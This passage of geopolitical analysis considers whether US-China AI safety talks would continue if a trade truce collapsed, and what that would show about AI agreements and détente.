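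What happens to the AI talks if the trade truce collapses would help to show whether the AI agreements have any effect of their own. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they may decide what happens to the truce after 10 January. If the truce collapses and the AI talks stop with it, better political relations were probably sustaining the talks. If officials go on meeting during a new trade war, the fear of AI accidents and attacks may be enough to sustain them. The talks would be evidence that AI agreements can cause détente only if each government also came to see the other's AI programme as less threatening, even while they quarrelled over trade.
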